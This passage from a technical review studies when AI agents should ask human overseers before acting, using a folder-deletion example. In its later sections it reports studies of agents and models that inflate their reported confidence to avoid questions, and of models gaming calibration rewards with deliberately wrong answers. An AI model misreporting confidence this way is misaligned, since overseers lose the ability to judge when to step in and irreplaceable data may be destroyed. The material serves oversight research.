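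When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the error variance by only 15%, and no number of models could reduce it by more than 23%. That 23% is also the only part of the error variance that shows up as disagreement between the models. Averaging the judgments of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the variance by 53%.

Disagreement among models can signal when to ask a human, even if their majority vote is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong,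 some model gave the right answer. An agent that asked a human whenever any model dissented would have caught those errors, though the weaker models' mistakes would also have led it to ask many needless questions. This approach may work less well for predicting an overseer's wishes about a particular folder, which may not be in the models' training data at all, unlike the answers to legal questions.

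### More varied models

Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models helps more when the models are trained separately from the start. Each model learned first from general text and then from human preferences. Summaries selected using five models that shared the first stage beat the original language model's output 87.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model and 90% for five models that each had their own first stage. But the overuse of lists and the longer summaries came from the groups with separate first stages.

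Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as developers average more reward models, the result of training approaches what the models' average judgement would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. If the models' errors cancel out, the result approaches what training on people's true preferences would produce, but averaging more models does not remove a bias they share.

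In the legal hold example, fifty models that ignore holds are no better than five. If the five were joined by a model that uses the list of holds and gives this folder 0.01, the equally weighted average would fall from 0.99 to 0.83, and the agent would ask. Designers should therefore vary what the models can take into account as well as how they learn. Khan and Šiljak reach a similar conclusion about their robot, which they think needs networks that read how objects respond. Someone still has to think of the missing feature, or at least give some model access to it.

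### A hypothesis for everything else

A designer who can't list every feature could add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the models is right. Suppose the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.05, and that under it the overseer is equally likely to say "delete it" or "keep it". The average for the folder then falls from 0.99 to about 0.97, and an answer is worth about 3.5, so the agent asks.

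The protection doesn't last. Each "delete it" has a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all and 0.99 under the other models, so every routine approval roughly halves the odds of the catch-all. After two approvals, the value of an answer is 1.6 and the agent stops asking, so it deletes the next folder even if that folder is the one under the hold.

The designer could instead assume that any folder may be an exception, at a fixed rate that approvals of other folders don't reduce. The agent would then ask about every folder at 0.99 if the rate was 3%, and about none of them if it was 1%. The designer can't determine the right rate from the agent's evidence, and so is in effect choosing the query rate by hand.

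### Checking the best model against past answers

Updating shows which hypothesis is best, but a designer can also check whether that hypothesis fits the answers. In the example with 60 answers, the answers that made the agent confident in 0.99 are also evidence against it. If 0.99 were right, three or more refusals in 60 would happen only about 2% of the time, and five or more in 100 only about 0.3% of the time.

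Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot check whether its model can account for the orders it receives, and keep obeying them if it can't. Comparing predictions with results also worked in the robot and driving studies. When Khan and Šiljak tested a robot on a slippery floor, the gap between what the networks predicted and what the camera then showed rose to 2.08 times its usual level, while disagreement among the networks fell.

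On the shared drive, though, the result of a deletion comes too late to save the deleted folder. The check can protect only later folders, and only if someone notices the loss or the agent asks about some folders it would otherwise delete. The check also works on groups of cases, so if one folder in a thousand is under a hold, the refusals will be too rare to stand out.

### Inferring low confidence when nothing fits

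Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this check into the updating itself. Their robot assumes that a person with preferences $\theta$ chooses a movement $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)},$$

where $C_\theta(x)$ is how bad the movement is under those preferences. If $\beta$ is large, the person nearly always picks the best movement, and if it is 0 they choose at random. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. This robot infers it together with $\theta$. If the most probable $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the person's behaviour looks random under all the hypotheses, which suggests that the right one is missing. The robot can then stop and ask.

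Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent preferences about efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. Its confidence was low under every hypothesis when they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference it could not represent.

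In another test, twelve people corrected a robot by pushing it as it moved. When they corrected something the robot couldn't represent, the version with a fixed $\beta$ changed other parts of its behaviour that had been fine. The version that inferred $\beta$ mostly ignored those corrections and ended up closer to what the person wanted. The two versions did about equally well when they could represent the preference.

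The method failed when a known feature happened to match the missing one. With a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. The same could happen on the shared drive. If every folder under a hold that the agent has encountered so far dates from 2023, the agent could attribute the refusals to the overseer wanting to keep folders from 2023. It will then confidently delete a folder from 2022 that is also under a hold.

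A robot can also have low confidence when it is able to represent what a person wants. In one case, the robot could represent the cup's distance from the table, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's measure favored lowering it immediately. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the preference clearly. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a preference the robot can't represent from a poor model of how people act on their preferences.

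The biggest limitation, according to the paper, is that a rich enough set of hypotheses can explain almost any behaviour. This matters for agents built on language models, which can generate a plausible reason for nearly every answer. The paper proposes collecting more varied input, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

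## Triggers that do not rely on the agent's own confidence

The value-of-information rule and the disagreement trigger both depend on the agent's beliefs about the overseer, so they can fail when those beliefs are wrong. A designer can instead base the trigger on the agent's record of past mistakes, have the agent ask whenever a case is unlike those it has asked about before, or have it ask about randomly chosen cases.

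### Setting a threshold from past answers

Conformal prediction turns an agent's scores into a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The agent acts if the set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a human.

Suppose the designer has 19 careful answers from the overseer and looks up the probability the agent had given each one beforehand. The three lowest are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.22. The designer wants the set to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, so they use the second-lowest value, 0.15, as the threshold. From then on, the set includes every answer the agent gives a probability of at least 0.15.

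| $p$ | Set of candidate answers | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | "delete it" | Deletes the folder |
| 0.80 | "delete it", "keep it" | Asks |
| 0.10 | "keep it" | Leaves the folder |

This works if the new folder and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new folder's true answer is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, from lowest to highest. It falls below the threshold only if it has one of the two lowest ranks, which happens 2 times in 20. In general, with $N$ past answers and a tolerated miss rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest value, where $k$ is $\epsilon(N+1)$ rounded down.

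The agent's probabilities need not be calibrated, because they serve only as scores. If the agent had been overconfident, it would have given some of the overseer's answers very low probabilities, and the second-lowest might have been 0.02. The agent would then ask about every folder with a probability between 0.02 and 0.98. Bad scores lead to more questions, but the set still contains the true answer 90% of the time.

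### A robot in a kitchen

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that plan with a language model. When a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the paper's system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter, and the model's probability for that letter is the option's score. If more than one option passes the threshold, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one.

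The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. They treated each multi-step task as one case and scored it by its worst step. This avoids a problem Lin and colleagues describe, that an agent's later steps depend on its earlier decisions and may not resemble the calibration data.

In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method, which added up the model's raw probabilities until they reached a tuned total, needed help in 81% of cases to match that success rate. A robot that never asked chose an acceptable plan 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer letters regardless of which options they labelled, KnowNo still reached its target but asked in 86% of cases. These models are old, but KnowNo makes up for worse confidence scores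 by asking more questions, whichever model it uses.

### Coverage on average and coverage in the case at hand

A 90% guarantee can leave the agent wrong much more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. When only two answers are possible, a set that contains both always includes the correct one, so all the errors fall on the folders the agent doesn't ask about. If it asks about half of the folders, up to 20% of its actions on the other half may be wrong. Deleting folders at that error rate loses 12 per folder. Asking becomes worthwhile for deletions at an error rate of 2%. To keep the rate in that half below this, the designer must set $\epsilon$ to 1%, which requires at least 99 past answers.

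The misses may also be concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose again that 5% of the folders are under a legal hold that the agent can't see. A threshold that is wrong about all of these and right about all the others still has the guaranteed 95% coverage. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where coverage is above the target for easy prompts and below it for hard ones. Without strong assumptions, no finite amount of data can guarantee the rate for each individual case. Designers can calibrate separately for groups they can tell apart, such as folders from the legal department, but this doesn't help with a hold that nobody recorded in the data.

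### When the overseer changes their mind

Past answers are a poor guide once the overseer wants something different. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, therefore adjust the threshold while the robot works. Their robot, which uses a method called ConformalDAgger, predicts the movement that a human expert would make and puts an interval around the prediction. After each step on which it sees the expert's actual movement, it changes the width $w$ of the interval:

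$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, a miss widens the interval nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the width settles where one movement in ten falls outside the interval. Dividing by $p_t$, the probability of seeing the expert's movement on that step, makes up for the steps that nobody observed. The robot asks for help when the interval gets wide.

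The long-run miss rate approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of cases, even if the expert changes their behaviour, so this method doesn't need exchangeable data. It guarantees little over a short run, though, and the researchers tuned the width at which the robot asks by hand.

One experiment compared ConformalDAgger with EnsembleDAgger, the disagreement trigger for robots, using three networks. A simulated arm had to put a cup where the expert wanted it, and after five rounds the expert changed the position. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps on which the expert gave input rose from about 20% to about 60%. With EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30%, because the networks had all learned the old position and the change didn't make them disagree. Right after the change, all of the expert's movements fell outside EnsembleDAgger's intervals, compared with 40% for ConformalDAgger. When the expert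 didn't change the position, the two methods performed about equally well. A real arm that wiped a whiteboard gave similar results when its operator switched from straight strokes to zigzags.

In all these tests, the expert also supplied the right movement on a random 20% of steps, whether or not the robot had asked. ConformalDAgger needs these unrequested corrections because its interval starts out narrow, and the robot doesn't ask when the interval is narrow. Without them, the robot could not have detected that the expert wanted something else.

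### Learning from a mentor without a fatal mistake

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks for help without using probabilities for what the human wants. It faces a long series of decisions, each with some chance of catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. They judge the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the series, which is the product of its chances at each step. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what the mentor would do.

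They prove that, in general, an agent whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and an agent that learns which is which in one section learns nothing about the others.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Its questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest and makes about 450,000 mistakes. No single mistake is very dangerous. In the construction, the average risk per mistake is 1 in 40,000 when the risk changes as gradually as the researchers assume. But the agent makes so many mistakes that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in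 77,000.

The positive result applies if the mentor's behaviour is learnable, meaning that an agent could pick it up from examples if mistakes were harmless. For example, an agent could learn the policy of an overseer who deletes every folder older than some cut-off, but not that of one whose wishes switch independently in every section. Formally, the set of possible policies must have bounded VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many arbitrary patterns of choices the set can reproduce. With the VC dimension, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, not picked one by one by an adversary. Under either condition, there is an agent whose query rate and total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's both approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

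At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one policy from its list of possible mentor policies, favouring those that have matched the mentor's answers so far. This policy proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor regardless, and uses the answer to update the weights on the policies.
3. It checks whether it has a sufficiently similar past case, one it asked about because it was unfamiliar, in which the mentor took the proposed action. If not, it asks and does what the mentor would do.
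4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Steps 1 and 2 limit how many wrong actions the agent proposes. Step 3 limits the harm from each, because the agent only takes an action if the mentor chose it in nearly the same situation. This check does not depend on how sure the agent is of the proposed action.

### What the proof assumes about similarity

Step 3 works only if similar situations call for similar actions. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that for some constant $L$ and any two situations,

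$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L \times \text{distance}(x, x').$$

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good distance measure would have to treat the two spots as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must measure distances perfectly, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet build a detector that does this. On the shared drive, a folder under a legal hold has to count as far from an ordinary one. If the distance depends only on names and dates, the agent treats the held folder as familiar and deletes it.

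The agent also needs a list of policies that includes the mentor's, and a mentor who is nearly always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no such mentor exists for it.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in a world with traps that the agent can't leave. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path, so if the agent falls into a trap, all the reward it misses from then on counts towards its shortfall. The agent's average shortfall still goes to zero, and so does its query rate, but very slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the query rate after $T$ decisions shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about four million ($2^{22}$) times as many decisions. Giving the agent a collection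 of past cases at the start could help a lot, because most of its questions go towards covering the space of situations.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor. The agent can either follow a policy it learned in training or abstain, which always earns 0, like leaving a folder alone. It learns only from the cases where it acts. The paper proves that an agent that acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss, and that no agent can learn safely if every case is very unfamiliar. But if cases are drawn independently from a fixed source and payoffs don't drop suddenly, an agent that tries its policy only in fairly familiar cases, and stops wherever the results are bad, has an average shortfall that goes to zero.

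Recognizing unfamiliar cases is harder in practice than the theory assumes. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor and compared ways of deciding when it should. Neither a standard novelty detector nor disagreement among several networks did better than handing over at random at the start of a level, perhaps because a small coin in a new place is a much subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

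Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent handed over control when its most likely action had a low probability, so its own confidence was of some use. In the other, it handed over control with a fixed probability at every step. This works in this game because an agent that has missed the coin wanders around harmlessly for longer, which gives it more chances to hand over. An earlier study, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), found that an agent relying on its own uncertainty tended to ask repeatedly only after it had gone wrong, which would be too late if the mistake were a deletion.

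### Asking at random

The random questions in ConformalDAgger's tests and in the mentor algorithm are both meant to get answers about cases the agent would otherwise have handled alone. A designer can add such checks to any rule. If the agent decides to act without asking, it must still ask with a fixed probability $r$.

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the agent's intended action on case $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the draw selects that case. For $n$ cases the agent would not have asked about, the estimated error rate is

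$$\hat e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i\, e_i}{r}.$$

Each $z_i$ equals 1 with probability $r$ whether or not the action is wrong, so the average value of $z_i e_i / r$ is $e_i$, and the estimate is unbiased. If the designer checks 2% of the cases, each mistake found counts as 50. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses the same argument to show that its agent can judge policies fairly from a random sample of the mentor's answers. Neither the agent's confidence nor its model of the overseer appears in the formula. But the argument fails if the agent can influence which cases are checked, for instance by steering checks towards folders it is sure about.

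The probability of a check can vary between cases, as long as it is never zero and the designer divides each checked case's result by the probability used for that case. It makes sense to check folders that may hold irreplaceable records more often than folders of old screenshots.

Rare errors take many checks to rule out. If 1% of the agent's unasked deletions were wrong, the chance of finding no mistake in 299 checks would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. So after about 300 checks without a mistake, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate:

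| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed with no mistake found | Total query cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (where asking about an ordinary folder becomes worthwhile) | 149 | 298 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.2% (the same point if a wrong deletion loses 1,000) | 1,497 | 2,994 |

At a checking rate of 2%, the agent must process about 15,000 such folders to collect 299 checks. The example drive has only 1,000 folders in all, so a designer would have to check a much larger share or pool results from many drives.

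### Why the value rule skips the checks

At $p = 0.999$, an answer is worth 0.1 and the penalty for asking is 2, so an agent following the rule never asks. Looking further ahead doesn't change this if the agent is certain it is calibrated, because it expects one mistake in a thousand and would attribute any more to bad luck.

An agent with some doubt about its calibration may see the benefit of checking. Suppose it has 10,000 folders to go through, each at 0.99 confidence, and gives a 1% chance that the true figure is 0.90. Checking 300 of them loses about 300 if the agent is calibrated. If it isn't, the checks will almost certainly reveal this, and asking about the remaining 9,700 folders then gains 8 on each. Weighted by the 1% chance, that gain is worth 776, so the checks are worthwhile. If the agent puts the chance at 0.1%, they aren't. The designer should therefore fix the share of folders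 to check in advance, because the agent may be overconfident about its calibration.

### Cost, rare disasters and careless overseers

With random checks, the designer chooses how often the agent asks and so knows how many questions to expect. With a conformal threshold, the designer chooses the miss rate instead, and the number of questions depends on how well the agent's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. KnowNo's help rate of 67% would be far too high for a coding agent. The mentor algorithm asks most often at the start and whenever the work changes, and the total number of questions depends on how varied the cases are.

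All three offer limited protection against a rare disaster. Suppose the agent would delete 10,000 folders without asking, and ten of them are under a legal hold but look like the rest. A conformal threshold with a 1% miss rate allows up to about 100 mistakes, so the agent could delete all ten and still stay within the guarantee. The mentor algorithm also deletes them because they resemble folders it has seen before, except for any that its random questions catch. Checking 2% of the folders at random has an 18% chance of catching at least one of the ten, at a total query cost of 400.

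If the folders under the hold had an unusual name or format, the mentor algorithm would probably do best, since it would ask about the first one it encountered. If nothing distinguishes them, the only safe choices are to ask about every folder or to make deletion reversible. Asking about all 10,000 folders costs 20,000, which is too much if the ten under the hold are worth 100 each, but well justified if each contains evidence worth 10,000.

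An overseer who approves almost anything undermines all three approaches. Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option, and Plaut and colleagues promise only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. A conformal threshold is calibrated on whatever answers the overseer gives. For folders at $p = 0.5$, an overseer who stops only 13.6% of unwanted deletions approves 93% of all deletions. A set containing only "delete it" therefore meets a 90% target, and the agent stops asking.

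Some newer methods allow for human error. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) also acts when the set contains a single answer, but otherwise uses records of several experts' past mistakes to choose whom to ask. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that conformal methods for limiting losses usually leave out the cost of a human review and the reviewer's error rate, and it includes both when calculating which cases should go to an expert. Like the system of Wilder and colleagues, both methods need some cases with a known right answer.

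Random checks underestimate the agent's error rate when the overseer is careless. If the overseer notices only 13.6% of wrong deletions, 300 checks without a refusal show only that the error rate is below about 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 2,200 checks, for a total query cost of 4,400. If the overseer opened each folder and always answered correctly, each query would cost twice as much, but 299 checks would be enough, for a total of about 1,200.

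## How pressure to ask less changes expressed confidence

Developers who think an agent asks too much can train it to ask less by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each question. If the agent asks only when its expressed confidence, the probability it reports, is below a threshold, this training also rewards it for reporting a higher number. A threshold that the designer set for honest reports then no longer works as intended.

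### Three ways to ask fewer questions

Suppose the overseer wants 90% of a certain kind of folder deleted. The agent believes this, reports 0.90 and asks. After training with a penalty on questions, it deletes these folders without asking, which loses 8 per folder compared with asking. Training could have changed any of three things:

| What training changed | Belief | Reported confidence | Asks? |
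|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| The belief | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| The report | 0.90 | 0.99 | No |
| The readiness to ask | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

The query rate falls equally in the last three rows, but each needs a different repair. If only the agent's readiness to ask has changed, a separate program can apply the value-of-information rule to the reported 0.90. If the report has changed, the designer needs another way to find out what the agent believes. If the belief has changed, the agent has no more accurate number to report, and the designer can find the error only by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. The reasoning models that asked fewer questions when they had more time to think could belong in any of these rows.

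To tell the changes apart, researchers could train copies of an agent under different penalties for asking and test them on the same new cases. They would record how often each copy asks, the confidence it reports, how often it is right, and its belief, using a measure that training did not reward. They need to record accuracy because a rise in belief that accompanies a rise in accuracy reflects ordinary learning.

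One way to measure belief is with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate an agent's beliefs about where it is, whether it has a key and whether a door is open, and also asks the agent directly. Another measure is the probability that a language model assigns to the words of its own answer.

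Reported confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four language models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". In seven of eight tests, ratings on a verbal scale predicted this later choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did not show this pattern overall. If reported confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to commit, training an agent to commit more often may raise the confidence it reports, even if no reward depends on those reports.

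### When a query penalty does no harm

Let $\lambda$ be the penalty for a question and $H$ the average loss that training records for a wrong deletion. In training, these take the place of the query cost and the true loss in the value-of-information rule. Take a group of folders that the agent can't tell apart, and let $f$ be the share that the overseer wants deleted. If the answers are correct, training favours asking when

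$$\frac{\lambda}{10} < f < 1 - \frac{\lambda}{H}.$$

If the penalty equals the true query cost of 2 and training records the full loss of 100, this range is the same as the value rule's, from 0.2 to 0.98, so pressure to ask less is just pressure to follow the rule.

A penalty of 8 would narrow the range to 0.80–0.92, which is right only when the overseer is in a meeting. The agent can also learn to ask too little even when the penalty is right. Suppose the people who grade its work notice only one wrong deletion in five, because most owners don't miss their folders until months later. The average loss recorded per wrong deletion is then 20, and the upper end of the range falls to 0.90. If the graders never notice a wrong deletion, any penalty for asking makes deleting score better than asking, however unlikely it is that the overseer wants the folder gone. The upper end depends only on the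 ratio of $\lambda$ to $H$, so overlooking half the harm lowers it as much as doubling the penalty.

Training with fixed payoffs also teaches the agent only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes the same point about models that can decline to answer, since each fixed penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to one level of confidence. An agent trained on ordinary folders would learn to delete at 0.98, and might also delete irreplaceable records at that threshold, when the right one is 0.998. Stating the threshold in the prompt may not help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which a model was trained with reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt and still didn't adjust its decisions to it.

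### Why a small penalty can move reports a long way

Now suppose that the agent reports a probability $q$ that the overseer wants the folder gone, and a separate program asks the overseer whenever $q$ is below 0.98. The developer scores each report by its squared error. If the agent believes $p$, its expected squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

An agent that believes $p$ but reports $q$ worsens its expected score by $(q - p)^2$, so without a penalty on questions, it does best to report what it believes. Reporting 0.98 when it believes 0.90 worsens the expected score by $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. If a question carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent gains 0.0036 by reporting 0.98 and avoiding the question.

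Reporting 0.98 is better for the agent than reporting its true belief $p$ when $(0.98 - p)^2 < \lambda$, which means $p$ is above $0.98 - \sqrt{\lambda}$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, the agent reports every belief from 0.88 to 0.98 as 0.98. The last column of the table assumes the agent's beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly over the range.

| Penalty for a question | Beliefs reported as 0.98 | How often these predictions come true |
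|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 97.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.948 to 0.98 | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 93% |
| 0.04 | 0.78 to 0.98 | 88% |

The width of the range is proportional to the square root of the penalty, so making the penalty a hundred times smaller makes the range only ten times narrower. A report that is slightly off adds very little squared error, so even a tiny penalty can outweigh that increase.

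At a penalty of 0.01, the agent deletes all the folders in this range and loses an average of 5 per folder compared with asking. A designer who checks the outcomes can learn that a report of 0.98 means 0.93 on average, but can't recover the agent's separate beliefs about each folder. If the overseer is in a meeting and only folders below 0.92 are worth asking about, the reports don't show which ones those are.

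This derivation assumes that the agent learns to maximize its score minus the penalty on each case, with equal weight on both, and that it can learn the threshold. It also assumes that the developer learns the right answer and scores the report whether or not anyone asks. The most important assumption is that no reward depends on what happens to the folder. Suppose training did count the harm from a wrong deletion in the same units. If a penalty of 0.01 represents a loss of 2 from asking, a wrong deletion that loses 100 should count as 0.5. At a belief of 0.90, not asking would then avoid the 0.01 penalty but add 0.05 in expected harm. The agent would have no reason to inflate any belief below 0.98.

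Forecasters who care about the decisions based on their forecasts have a similar incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that an expert with an interest in such a decision gains by misreporting unless the scoring rule compensates for that interest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI agents, modeling a user who relies on an agent's reported confidence to decide whether to hand over a task. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period version of the model, and an agent that cares mainly about the present does best to exaggerate its confidence.

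Arghal and colleagues tested a language model, which claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Since the model had this information, its report probably changed without its belief changing. They estimate that such reports eliminated 68% of the gains from handing tasks over. Most of that loss occurred because the reports had lost information, so even a user who knew about the exaggeration could not have avoided that part of the loss.

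### Rewarding only correct answers

Training can raise a model's reported confidence even when the model asks no questions that could be penalized. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes training two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. One version earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also reported its confidence, and the squared error of that report was subtracted from its reward. The researchers then tested both versions on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets.

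| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone reduced the model's calibration error on the task it had practised, but mainly because the model got more answers right. On the other tasks, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration error rose. In both cases, the error after this training matched the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model always reported 100% confidence. Before training, its average reported confidence can't have been above about 93%.

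It is less clear whether the model's beliefs changed too. After training for correctness alone, its stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 50% of the time, no better than chance. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers ranked them correctly 72% of the time, so the model had some information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. But a simple probe of its activations was right only 55% of the time, and stated confidence had been little better than chance before training as well, at 54%.

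The calibration term reversed most of the damage. Prompting the correctness-only model to think about its uncertainty cut its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward helped more than the extra reasoning did. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still far too large for an agent whose decisions depend on the difference between 0.97 and 0.99. The method can also fail to improve calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned attempts with a similar reward on a larger model. In the longest attempt, average reported confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81.

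### How much weight to put on the score

A model can also improve its calibration by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward doesn't encourage this. If the model's reported confidence equals its probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

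This depends on the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares reward functions on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions with sources removed at random.

| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
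| Correctness only | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | $2p^2 - p$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the third row, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is better because it earns 0. The model gave up mostly on harder questions, as the theory predicts. With the same reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero on a difficult set of mathematics problems but stayed normal on an easier set. An incentive to misreport may therefore have no effect in one training run and a very large effect in another, which is also a reason to be cautious about the derivation for query penalties.

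Tan and colleagues also ranked eight reward functions by how heavily they punish overconfidence compared with underconfidence. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Functions that punished overconfidence more heavily generally produced less of it, except in one test where many answers were in the wrong format. A developer who expects a query penalty to inflate reported confidence could use such a function to counteract it, though nobody seems to have tested the two together.

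### Confidence about a whole task

A step can look fine in a task that is bound to fail, so an agent that works in many steps needs to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to report this probability at every step and scored each report against the final outcome. In simulated household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

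In a separate test on recorded shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six ways of scoring confidence. Confidence reports trained with these methods ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones 82–88% of the time, compared with 56% after training on the task alone and 50% for the untrained agent. But much of this skill may come from simple cues. In household tasks and a text-based game, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained reports.

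In tests that allowed for this, the agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such an agent would be better at deciding before it starts whether to ask than at noticing that it has gone wrong. Each version in the live tests also came from a single training run.

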